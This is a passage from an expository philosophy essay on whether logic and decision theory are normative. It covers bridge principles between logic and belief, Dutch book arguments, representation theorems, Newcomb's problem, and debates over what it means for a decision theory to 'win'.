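Scope matters most for the administrator. Under a narrow-scope principle, if she believes the premises, then she ought to believe the conclusion. Once she has the two beliefs about fees, she is therefore obliged to believe that only the rich will enrol. Under a wide-scope principle, she ought to be such that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion. This requirement applies to the combination of beliefs, so she can satisfy it by accepting the conclusion or by giving up either her belief about the effect of fees or her belief that fees are high. After reading the records, she can give up her belief about the effect of fees without violating the principle.

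The wide-scope principle also answers Broome's objection. It requires only that if the administrator believes the chancellor is a spy, then she believes the chancellor is a spy. She cannot fail to meet this requirement, and it implies nothing about whether she ought to believe this.

MacFarlane's remaining option has "ought" in both halves: if she ought to believe the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion. This avoids the trouble with the records, since once she has seen them she ought not to believe both premises. But it doesn't help with the preface, where the author apparently ought to believe each of her claims, and ought not to believe their conjunction.

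Four of the principles are enough to show how the choices interact. MacFarlane himself defends a combination of the last two in the table.

| if the premises imply the conclusion, then | contrary evidence | clutter | unprovable consequences | preface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if she believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| she ought to (believe the conclusion if she believes the premises) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
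| she ought to (not disbelieve the conclusion if she believes the premises) | passes | passes | partly passes | fails |
| she has a reason to (believe the conclusion if she believes the premises) | passes | partly passes | partly passes | passes |

The second principle fails because of the clutter problem. To satisfy it, the administrator would have to believe every trivial consequence of her belief that fees are high, such as that fees are high or pigs can fly, or give up that belief. The third principle lets her ignore these consequences, since she does not have to believe something in order not to disbelieve it. It also lets her suspend judgement about an arithmetical theorem that she cannot prove. But if she disbelieves the theorem because it looks absurd, she breaks the principle and has no way of finding out that she has broken it.

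According to the fourth principle, she has some reason to accept even trivial and unprovable consequences if she keeps the beliefs that imply them. This is less odd than it sounds, because the effort of working them out can outweigh that reason. The book's author likewise has a reason to believe the conjunction of her claims, but the evidence that she makes mistakes outweighs it.

The fourth principle does best against Harman, but MacFarlane thought it too weak on its own for simple cases. Someone who believes both premises of an obvious argument and still rejects the conclusion seems to have gone wrong, whatever other reasons she may have. The third principle captures this because its "ought" cannot be outweighed. But someone can satisfy the third principle while believing A, believing B, and declining to take any view on "A and B". She seems obtuse, and under the fourth principle she at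 least has a reason to believe the conjunction.

The third principle still has trouble with the preface, because the author disbelieves the conjunction of her own claims. MacFarlane answers that the author has two conflicting obligations. Logic requires her not to disbelieve the conjunction, but her evidence requires her to disbelieve it, so whatever she does, she will fall short through no fault of her own. Steinberger thinks that philosophers should accept such a conflict only as a last resort. MacFarlane's answer keeps logical obligations strict, but it gives up the idea that they are final, since logic does not settle which obligation she should violate.

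### Advice, evaluation and blame

Many of the principles become more plausible if they apply only to consequences that the person recognises. Nobody would then be at fault for missing a proof too long to fit in the universe. MacFarlane objected that, under this restriction, the less logic a person knows, the freer she is to believe whatever she likes, even though people study logic partly to find out what they ought to have believed already.

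Steinberger argues that MacFarlane and Harman were answering different questions. A norm can be a *directive*, which guides someone who is making up her mind, an *evaluation*, which measures her beliefs against an objective standard, or an *appraisal*, which is a basis for praising or blaming her. Directives differ from evaluations much as procedures differ from criteria. Appraisals differ from evaluations because a person who reasons sensibly from misleading evidence can fall short of the objective standard without deserving blame. MacFarlane's objection is reasonable for evaluations, which need not depend on what a person knows. But Harman had asked for directives, and nobody can follow a directive that depends on facts she has no way of detecting.

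Steinberger then proposes a directive to meet Harman's challenge. If, in a person's best estimation, certain premises imply a conclusion, and she is considering the conclusion or has reason to consider it, then she has a reason to (believe the conclusion if she believes the premises). The phrase "best estimation" excludes consequences she cannot discover, and the condition about considering the conclusion avoids clutter. Because the reason has wide scope, applying to the whole conditional in parentheses, the administrator can revise her beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. Because it is only a reason, the author's evidence of her own fallibility can outweigh it.

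MacFarlane's remaining point is that a mere reason seems too weak when a consequence is obvious. Steinberger replies that some norms take priority over others in some situations but not in all. For example, politeness may matter more than honesty when a friend asks whether her baby is cute, but not when more is at stake. In ordinary reasoning with a few premises, the reason to respect logic takes precedence over general worries about one's own fallibility, so it works almost like an "ought". Those worries take precedence when many beliefs are involved, as in a book.

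However, the number of beliefs does not seem quite the right measure. If a person's doubt about each of 100 premises is one in a million, Field's inequality limits her doubt about the conclusion to one in ten thousand, and she has no excuse for rejecting it. But if she has a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent claims, and this is enough for her to believe them, her credence in their conjunction should be only 0.49. So the relevant measure is how much doubt has accumulated, and to judge that she needs some sense of how confident she is in each premise. Harman wanted to keep degrees of confidence out of principles of reasoning. Steinberger could answer that a rough sense is enough, without calculation, but then the person applies the directive by informal judgement.

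She needs informal judgement elsewhere too. An earlier version of Steinberger's directive relied on the person's own ability to work out what follows. He changed it because someone who is bad at logic may do better to trust a friend, so she has to judge whose reasoning to rely on. She must also decide whether her reasons for doubting a conclusion are strong enough to make her give up a premise, and Steinberger leaves that question to a full theory of reasoning. On his account, logic limits which combinations of beliefs are open to a person, but her choice among them nearly always depends on other norms, mainly about evidence.

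Some defenders of logic have looked for the connection in invalid arguments instead. "The sun has risen every day so far" does not logically imply "the sun will rise tomorrow". A person who recognises this ought not to *deduce* the second claim from the first, although she may well believe it on other grounds, such as induction. A norm of this form can be strict and still avoid most of Harman's objections. It never requires anyone to believe anything, so it causes no clutter, and it does not require the author in the preface paradox to give up any beliefs. It must count a failed deduction as a kind of deduction, since otherwise it would forbid something that cannot happen. But it avoids the objections by governing only one method of arriving at beliefs. Someone who obeys it perfectly could still hold any set of beliefs, including a contradictory one, provided she did not reach them by deductions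 she took to be invalid.

### Deriving the principles from other norms

MacFarlane and Steinberger both test bridge principles against intuitions about cases, and those intuitions conflict. In *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms*, Claire Field (not Hartry Field) and Jacinto (2022) instead start from general norms about belief and work out which bridge principles follow. They consider only evaluations, and they understand "ought" in terms of ideal worlds. A person ought to be a certain way if she is that way in every possible world in which her beliefs and knowledge are, for her, as good as they could be.

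One of their starting points is the truth norm: a person ought to believe a claim only if it is true. The third principle in the table follows from it. In outline, and taking disbelief in a claim to be belief in its negation, the argument runs:

1. In every ideal world, all the person's beliefs are true.
2. Suppose that the premises imply the conclusion, and that in some ideal world she believes the premises. The premises are then true there, and so is the conclusion.
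3. If she also disbelieved the conclusion in that world, its negation would have to be true there as well, which is impossible.
4. So in no ideal world does she believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion.

Anyone who rejects the bridge principle because of the preface must therefore reject the truth norm too, at least as an evaluation. The book's author has inconsistent beliefs, so at least one is false, and in that respect she falls short of the ideal. But it doesn't follow that she deserves criticism or that she should change her mind about anything. Field and Jacinto compare evaluations with the requirements for a triple axel, which stay the same whether or not the skater is fit enough to perform one.

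They also derive the second principle in the table, which requires a person to believe the conclusion, not just to avoid disbelieving it. They use a new norm, Immodesty, under which a person ought to believe whatever is true in every world that is ideal for her. In all such worlds her senses work properly and nobody is deceiving her, so an ideal believer will believe this too. Their example is a woman who sees a red wall in perfect light but refuses to believe that it is red, because for all she believes a friend may have tampered with the lamps. Leaving that possibility open undermines her good reasons for believing that the wall is red.

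The derivation works, roughly, because the model represents a person's beliefs by the worlds they leave open. Immodesty ensures that an ideal believer leaves open only ideal worlds, and no ideal world breaks the laws of logic. If the premises are true in every world she leaves open, the conclusion is true in all of them too, so in the model she believes it. She does not have to derive or store anything, so clutter cannot arise for her. But the clutter problem concerns how real people use their limited memories, and an evaluation for ideal believers does not address it.

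Immodesty is also harder to accept than the truth norm. An ideal believer has only true beliefs, so by Immodesty she believes that all her beliefs are true. The author who admits in her preface that her book contains errors is sensible to do so, because she is not an ideal believer. Immodesty may be correct about ideal believers, but it is bad advice for anyone who has evidence of her own mistakes.

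The derivation from the truth norm is the more revealing of the two on the question of final authority. Logic establishes that certain premises imply a conclusion, but the "ought" comes from the norm that beliefs should be true, which is not a theorem of logic. Similar reasoning applies to the step from "red" to "coloured". Field and Jacinto argue that their results suggest, but do not strictly imply, that logic is exceptionally normative compared with at least some sciences. Even if they are right, an explanation of why someone should respect logic would appeal to truth.

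On dialogical accounts, such as Catarina Dutilh Novaes's, the "ought" comes from the way people argue with each other. Someone who asserts a claim invites others to rely on it. If they show that it has a false consequence, she has to answer them or withdraw the claim. The norms of logic apply primarily to exchanges like this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they come to affect private reasoning when people internalise the public practice. This account fits several of Harman's objections. Nobody in a discussion has to defend trivial consequences that no one raises, or answer for a theorem that no one can prove. If a colleague confronts the administrator with the enrolment records, she can withdraw either of her claims about fees.

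The preface is harder to handle this way. The author has asserted every claim in her book and also that the book contains an error, so a critic can point out that her assertions conflict. Most readers would find the critic tiresome, presumably because they understand what prefaces are for. If so, the purposes of the practice determine when a demand for consistency is appropriate, and someone has to judge what those purposes are. Sinan Dogramaci, who also gives logical norms a social role, holds that people call certain rules of deduction "rational" to coordinate how they form beliefs, so that each can benefit from what others find out. He concludes that no general theory of rationality is possible.

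## What the theorems of decision theory justify

The bridge principles depended on some norm besides logic, such as the norm that beliefs should be true. Defenders of probability theory and expected utility theory have often hoped to justify their rules with weaker assumptions. Their theorems seem to show that anyone who breaks the rules does badly by her own standards, either because she accepts bets that lose money whatever happens or because her preferences are inconsistent.

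### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. This violates the probability axioms, which require her credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A bookmaker offers her one ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another that pays a dollar if it does not. Each is worth 60 cents to her, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

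The argument from such cases to the probability axioms runs as follows:

1. A person with a credence of $q$ in a claim regards $q$ dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true, whether she is buying or selling.
2. If her credences violate the axioms, then some set of tickets, traded at the prices she regards as fair, loses her money in every possible case.
3. If her credences obey the axioms, no such set exists.
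4. It is irrational to have credences that permit a sure loss when other credences would not.
5. So her credences ought to obey the axioms.

Steps 2 and 3 are theorems, and the proof of step 3 is short. If she obeys the axioms, every ticket at its fair price has an expected profit of zero by her own probabilities, and so does any finite collection of these tickets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected profit.

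The other premises are philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the theorems don't settle exactly how credences are linked to bets, or what kind of problem the prospect of a sure loss is. The woman may dislike gambling. In the discussion of *Dutch books and decision theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, one objection is that a bet at a fair price has no expected gain, so anyone who has to spend time or money placing it has a reason to decline. She might also notice that the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, and refuse to pay $1.20 for both although she would have paid 60 cents for either. To exclude this, the argument must also assume that the fair price of a package is the sum of the fair prices of its parts.

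A Dutch book can also be very hard to notice. One commenter in the same discussion imagines $n$ statements, each built from simpler claims, and a ticket on each that costs 1 dollar and pays $n+1$ dollars if the statement is true. Someone who sells all the tickets takes in $n$ dollars. If at least one statement has to be true, she pays out at least $n+1$ dollars and is sure to lose. If the statements are "rain and wind", "rain and no wind" and "no rain", anyone can see that one has to be true. With hundreds of long statements, checking this means deciding whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, and no known method does that quickly in every case. So people can't always avoid Dutch books by looking out for them, although a defender can still use them as a criterion for judging credences.

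Many defenders say the argument exposes an inconsistency, rather than a risk of losing money. If the woman would pay 60 cents for each ticket but only a dollar for the pair, she has put two prices on the same thing, and the bookmaker merely reveals this. David Christensen defended a version of this argument in 1996. It applies even to people who never gamble, but it relies on the requirement that people value things coherently instead of on the plain badness of losing money. Someone who doubts that credences must be coherent may doubt this requirement too.

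Alan Hájek pointed out in 2008 that the same credences permit a sure gain. If the woman sells the two tickets instead of buying them, she collects $1.20, pays out one dollar, and is 20 cents better off whatever the weather. Every violation of the axioms permits a sure gain in this way, because she regards her prices as fair for both buying and selling and so can always reverse the bets. If a possible sure loss counts against her credences, it is hard to see why a possible sure gain should not count in their favour.

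Hájek also offered a repair, which is to consider all the bets a person regards as fair *or favourable*. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy both tickets at 40 cents each, making a sure gain of 20 cents without violating any axiom. So everyone can make sure gains, but only people who violate the axioms can suffer sure losses from bets they regard as fair or favourable. The repair works mathematically, but it doesn't establish how much a merely possible loss matters to someone who is unlikely to meet such a bookmaker.

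Some of the probability axioms may not need a Dutch book argument. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it is natural to think that the rule keeping credences between 0 and 1 is a convention for representing strength of belief, not a norm of rationality. Someone who rated her confidence at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 would not be making a mistake, and nobody should conclude that she would pay 60 dollars for a ticket that pays at most one dollar. If the rule is a convention, Dutch book arguments need to justify only the addition axiom.

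### Representation theorems

The other main argument starts from preferences. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and walking dry without a burden if it doesn't. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the general form of a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, then there are a unique probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, which one can choose, as with a temperature scale.

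Some of the constraints are easy to accept, at least at first. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Savage illustrates his sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican would win. By this principle, he should buy without waiting to find out who wins. Other constraints serve mainly to make the proof work. In Savage's framework, an agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so the walker has to rank an act that keeps her dry and unburdened whether or not it rains, even though no such act exists.

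The proof works roughly by treating preferences as measurements. If the walker would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, the proof assigns rain a probability above one half. Comparisons with longer series of tosses narrow that probability down. Given the probabilities, her preferences among gambles fix the spacing between her utilities.

The normative argument then has two premises:

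1. A person's preferences ought to meet the constraints.
2. If they do, one can describe her as maximising expected utility with credences that obey the probability axioms.
3. So she ought to have such credences and maximise expected utility.

Savage's support for the first premise was an appeal to judgement. He recommended the sure-thing principle because hardly any other principle of decision outside logic is so readily accepted. Not everyone shares that judgement, since many people violate the principle in the choices known as the Allais paradox. Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, describes how economists changed their minds about the independence axiom, the principle's mathematical equivalent for known probabilities. Paul Samuelson had been a fierce critic of expected utility as a description of how people choose, but he came to find the axiom compelling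 as a norm. He and Jacob Marschak then persuaded William Baumol, whose objections to the theory had been normative as well as descriptive.

Małecka objects that axioms do not make a theory normative, since many theories have axioms and prescribe nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatised expected utility in 1944, did not present their axioms as conditions that people ought to meet. Even if the axioms correctly define rational preference, she argues, the theory only defines what being rational consists in, and it does not follow that people ought to behave that way.

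### Why the argument fails

Meacham and Weisberg's main objection applies even if everyone accepts the constraints. The two premises imply only that a person ought to have preferences that *someone could describe* as maximising expected utility, not that she ought to maximise expected utility by her actual credences and desires. Suppose Jones has a glass of single malt, and drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink and does so. If all his preferences match those of some imaginary puritan, they meet every constraint, and the argument gives no grounds for criticising him.

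The same gap appears when theorists use the theorem to find out what someone believes and wants. Someone can behave as if they had beliefs and desires that they lack, just as a cash machine behaves like a human bank teller without being one. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, because it derives them only from his preferences.

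One might reply that this is impossible, because a state of mind that never affected Holmes's preferences would not be a desire to endanger anyone. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply adds an assumption that the theorem does not supply. Christensen had called this assumption Representation Accuracy: if the theorem yields a probability function and a utility function for an agent, they describe the agent's actual credences and utilities. The argument is valid with this assumption, so its success depends on whether the assumption is true.

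There is no evidence for the psychological claim that people whose preferences satisfied the theorems' constraints would have numerical credences and multiply them by utilities. Actual people don't satisfy the constraints, so nobody has observed the minds of people who do. Many shoppers, for example, will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. If someone's preferences did satisfy the constraints, her beliefs might still not be numerical, and some other process might keep her preferences in order. Meacham and Weisberg compare the assumption to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which nobody has evidence for or against.

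If Representation Accuracy is a definition of "credence" and "utility", it is true but makes the norm empty. The norm does not apply to people who violate the constraints, because they have no credences or utilities in the defined sense, and people who meet the constraints maximise expected utility automatically. Even if everybody ought to become the sort of agent who has such credences and utilities, that would not determine whether Jones should drink the whisky, since either choice maximises expected utility for some pair of credence and utility functions.

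Another response is to accept the weaker conclusion that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this concedes the point, because the weaker conclusion only repeats the premise that preferences ought to meet the constraints. That seems a little harsh, since a person may accept the constraints one at a time without realising that together they rule out caring about anything except expected utility, and she can learn this from the theorem. But the theorem gives her no new reason to accept the constraints, and she may reject one once she learns what they imply.

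The functions are also less unique than they look. Standard theorems assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that without this assumption, the same preferences fit different combinations of credences and utilities. The walker had a credence of 0.6 in rain and valued carrying an umbrella equally in any weather. Suppose instead that her credence in rain is 0.5, and that she values carrying the umbrella at 6 in the rain and 4 when it's dry. Getting wet is worth 0 to her, and walking dry without the umbrella is worth 8. The expected utilities are still 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. We can't tell from her preferences alone which description is right, and it is hardly irrational to value an umbrella more when it rains.

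### Zynda's other scale

Lyle Zynda found a different kind of alternative in 2000, in which the function that stands in for credence isn't a probability at all. Take the probability function $p$ from the theorem and define

$$b(A) = 9\,p(A) + 1.$$

This function gives 1 to an impossible claim and 10 to a certain one. It breaks the addition axiom, because with $p(\text{rain}) = 0.6$ it gives 6.4 to rain and 4.6 to no rain, which add up to 11. An agent who maximised the sum of utilities weighted by $b$ would sometimes choose differently from an expected utility maximiser, but a small change to the rule removes the difference. For each act, she subtracts the plain sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

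$$V(A) = \sum_j b(S_j)\,u(O_{A,j}) - \sum_j u(O_{A,j}) = 9 \times EU(A).$$

On the original umbrella numbers, the two methods compare like this:

| | take the umbrella | leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| expected utility with $p$ | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| sum weighted by $b$ | 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55 | 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 = 46 |
| after subtracting the utilities | 55 − 10 = 45 | 46 − 10 = 36 |

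The last row is always nine times the first, so the two methods put all acts in the same order. If preferences that fit $p$ show that an agent has probabilistic credences, they seem to show equally well that she has credences that violate the probability axioms and chooses by a different rule.

Zynda concluded that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that every representation of her preferences has in common. On this view, she can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg find this too coarse, because differences in how much more likely one claim seems than another help explain why people hesitate over some choices and not others. Nobody hesitates over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but most people would have to think about whether to stake it on Bush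 being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one.

A less drastic response is to treat $p$ and $b$ as two scales for one quantity, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. The comparison with temperature suits $b$, because multiplying by 9 and adding 1 preserves the relative sizes of differences in confidence, but it doesn't suit every function. Meacham and Weisberg use $1/(1-p) - 2$, which runs from −1 for an impossible claim to infinity for a certain one and greatly stretches differences near certainty. If $p$ and $b$ describe the same state of mind, probabilism requires only that a person's confidence have a structure that *some* additive scale could measure, not that it take particular numbers. We would still need a reason why confidence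 should have that structure.

### The best defence of the theorems

Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm instead of a claim about psychology. His principle, Informed Preference, is that a person who is more confident of one claim than another ought to prefer winning a prize if the first is true to winning the same prize if the second is true. The principle allows that Holmes's state of mind is possible but counts it as irrational. If Holmes's preferences ought to meet the constraints, and his credences ought to fit his preferences, then it seems his credences ought to be the probabilities in the theorem.

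But the theorem shows only that no other *probability function* fits the preferences. Informed Preference concerns only which of two claims seems more likely, so $b$ satisfies it as well as $p$ does, and so does any other function that puts claims in the same order. The argument therefore supports rules about order, which Bruno de Finetti had already formulated:

- a logical truth is more likely than a contradiction;
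- nothing is more likely than a logical truth or less likely than a contradiction;
- if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

This is probably the most a representation theorem can support, given the constraints and Informed Preference. It is not trivial, since the rule about "or" excludes some rival theories of rational belief. Meacham and Weisberg accept that the reasoning works but doubt that it is worth much. De Finetti's rules are more plausible than the constraints on preference used to derive them, so someone who doubted the rules would be unlikely to accept the premises.

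Other philosophers want better theorems. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* also objects that the usual theorems do not guarantee that $p$ measures an agent's confidence, and it seeks a theorem that, on a realist interpretation, would imply that $p$ does. Such a theorem could justify representing credences with numbers, but showing that credences ought to be additive would still require a premise about how people's confidence ought to be arranged.

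Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend the norms of decision theory the way people defend norms in ethics, by weighing arguments for and against them and checking them against considered judgements about cases. Representation theorems are useful for this, because anyone who rejects expected utility can use them to find out which constraints she has to give up, but the theory's authority then comes from the weighing and not from the theorems.

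### Winning and Newcomb's problem

One way to avoid having to defend axioms might be to judge theories of rationality by their results. On this view, the right theory is the one whose followers get more of what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea on LessWrong with the slogan that rationalists should win. It is appealing because it seems to let people choose between theories by counting money or utility instead of consulting their intuitions about axioms. But people disagree about how to count in the case that made the slogan popular.

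In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

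| | he predicted one box | he predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how likely it is *given* that the agent performs the act. Treating utility as equal to money, she calculates:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

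So she should take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and her choice can't affect that, so she uses the same probability $q$ that the box is full for both acts:

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$\text{both: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000$$

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever $q$ is.

Evidential decision theorists can point out that people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that these people faced different boxes. They judge a choice by comparing what someone got with what she *would have got* from the same boxes by choosing differently. Someone who took both and left with $1,000 would otherwise have had nothing, and someone who took one and left with a million passed up another thousand. By that comparison,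 taking both boxes is always better. Each theory does better by its own comparison, and a larger sample of players would not settle the disagreement, because nobody disputes the average winnings.

The intuition about winning can also favour causal decision theory. In a case called Evidential Blackmail, a reliable predictor sends someone a letter demanding money only if either no disaster has happened and she will pay, or a disaster has happened and she won't. Paying is good evidence that no disaster has happened, so evidential decision theory recommends it, though paying prevents nothing. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay are better off. But among people in general, those disposed to pay suffer the disaster just as often as everyone else and lose the payment as well. Many people feel that refusing wins here, and count this in favour of causal decision theory. The results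 can favour either theory only once someone has decided whether to compare outcomes among recipients of the letter or among people in general.

Supporters of a third family, logical decision theories, say that it gives the better result in both cases. These theories tell an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone predicts or copies it, so she takes one box and refuses to pay. This comparison is between ways of deciding, so a causal decision theorist can agree that it would be good to be the kind of person who takes one box and still say that someone already standing in front of the boxes should take both.

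### Four readings of winning

DiGiovanni and Clifton, two AI safety researchers, generalise this point in the essay *Winning isn't enough*. They had often heard that one can choose between decision theories by asking which gets the most utility, and that theories with imprecise credences are wrong because other approaches outperform them. They consider four things "winning" might mean and argue that none gives much guidance.

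A strategy is dominated if the agent is certain that some other strategy would be better for her. Dutch book arguments and representation theorems both rely on the premise that such strategies are bad. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that they show, at most, that an agent's behaviour should be consistent with *some* prior credences and *some* utility function. They do not show which credences she should have, or even that her credences should be precise.

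Suppose the walker thinks that the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and can't narrow it down. On the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is better below 0.5 and taking it is better above, so she may regard both as permissible. She might then choose by a further principle, such as picking the act whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. An observer could describe her choice as maximising expected utility with a credence of 0.55, even though she never used that number. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a rule for imprecise credences, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that protects an agent who follows it from sure losses over a sequence of choices. A critic of such a rule has to say what is wrong with the principles behind it. The critic might object that precise credences are simpler, for instance, but that objection relies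 on a principle of simplicity.

Even the requirement to avoid dominated strategies is not entirely neutral between theories of rationality. On Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, a person today and the same person tomorrow count as separate decision-makers. If so, she may not be obliged to make tomorrow's choices fit with today's, even if the two together guarantee a loss.

**Long-run performance.** Statisticians and computer scientists often judge a method by its regret, which is how much less it earned than the best available strategy would have. A gambler who faces a row of slot machines can try them all, keep track of the winnings and gradually favour the best, so that her average regret shrinks towards zero. Logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims, has a similar guarantee. DiGiovanni and Clifton object that these guarantees assume the agent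 can observe the results she cares about and try again as often as she likes. They want to know whether an intervention on an advanced AI system would prevent a catastrophe, but they can observe only indirect signs of this, and some mistakes would be permanent. A guarantee about infinitely many plays is also of little use to a gambler if one of the machines might ruin her on the first play.

**Past performance.** People often recommend a rule of thumb for its past success, which is a reason to trust it now only if whatever made it work is still present. Going with one's gut is a poor way to pick stocks but a sensible way to judge people's characters, since psychology makes it unsurprising that human intuitions are fairly good at this. Even a forecaster who avoids theories and just looks up how often similar things have happened has to decide which things are similar. If she justifies that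 decision by the success of her earlier judgments of similarity, the same question arises about those.

One could stop the regress by making "do what has worked" a basic principle. DiGiovanni and Clifton see little reason to do this, because past success at smaller goals is not what anyone ultimately wants, and they think an expectation of future success should have reasons behind it. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, might provide such a reason, since it is simpler to suppose that a rule will keep working than that it will suddenly stop, but they doubt that this argument succeeds. Past success can't justify the razor itself, because, as Yudkowsky had noted, the hypothesis that it worked until 8 October 2007 and then stopped fits everything observed up to that day.

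Some people reject a theory of rationality because its recommendations are counterintuitive. DiGiovanni and Clifton often hear that imprecise credences must be a mistake, because having such credences leaves people clueless about whether trying to do good does any good in the long run. They reply that if acts are good because of their consequences, a theory can't be wrong merely because it recommends a surprising act. To them, testing a theory by its recommendations looks like abandoning consequentialism.

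This seems too quick, since an intuition can be evidence about a theory without being what makes the theory true or false. Bernoulli gave up Pascal's rule because of an intuition about the St. Petersburg lottery, and he was still assessing gambles by their outcomes. A critic of imprecise credences could likewise say that a theory is probably mistaken if it implies that nobody can tell whether helping people has good consequences. DiGiovanni and Clifton do allow that intuitions about which acts have good consequences can guide reasoning. But on either view, someone has to judge how far to trust the intuition, so this reading of winning does not provide the objective test people wanted from it.

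### Substantive principles

DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that beliefs and decisions must rest partly on principles that people accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, the principle of indifference and a principle that beliefs should fit the evidence. An agent who combines precise credences with Occam's razor and conditionalization can define winning as maximising expected utility by credences that began by favouring simple hypotheses and took account of all her evidence. Someone who starts from other principles will get a different standard. DiGiovanni and Clifton prefer to suspend judgement wherever the principles they accept do not settle a question, and they admit that this may leave an impartial altruist without guidance about the far future.

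They do not claim that any of these principles is true independently of what people think. They write that, in some sense, probably anything goes. They compare this with ethics, where someone who doubts that moral facts exist can still reflect on whether it is acceptable to care only about her neighbours.

A reader of the essay questioned its example of Occam's razor, suggesting that the razor might be less a guide to which hypothesis to believe than to which plausible hypothesis to test next, because a simple hypothesis is in a sense the easiest to disprove. That would give the razor a practical justification, as a way of reducing uncertainty quickly. It might suit a scientist who can run one experiment after another, but an agent who has to act before the tests are finished still needs credences in the remaining hypotheses, and a rule about the order of testing doesn't supply them.

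## Whether coherence requirements give us reasons

Suppose the formal rules describe rationality correctly, so that a fully rational person has consistent beliefs, credences that obey the probability axioms, and transitive preferences. Someone could accept this and still ask why she ought to be fully rational.

Not every requirement gives people a reason to meet it, so we can ask whether coherence requirements do, even though calling someone irrational is usually a criticism. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) report in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* that John Broome treats rationality as one source of requirements among many, alongside morality, prudence, fashion and Catholicism. Fashion may require wide trousers this year, but someone who doesn't care about fashion may have no reason to buy any. If coherence requirements are like those of fashion, a formal theory could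 describe them perfectly and still give no one a reason to meet them.

### Kolodny's argument

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny argued that people do not in general have reasons to meet the requirements of rationality. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, an intention or an act. For example, dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain.

Recall the university administrator who came to believe on a whim that the chancellor is a spy. Suppose she concludes that she ought to search his office, and decides to do it. Her attitudes fit together perfectly. In particular, she satisfies enkrasia, the requirement to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. But nothing supports her belief about the chancellor, and she has no good reason to search his office. Applied to her, Kolodny's argument runs:

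1. If rationality is normative, there is always a reason to do what it requires.
2. Once the administrator believes that she ought to search the office, rationality requires her to intend to search it.
3. So if rationality is normative, she has a reason to intend this merely because she believes that she ought to do it.
4. A belief cannot create a reason in this way, least of all a belief that rests on a whim.
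5. So rationality is not normative.

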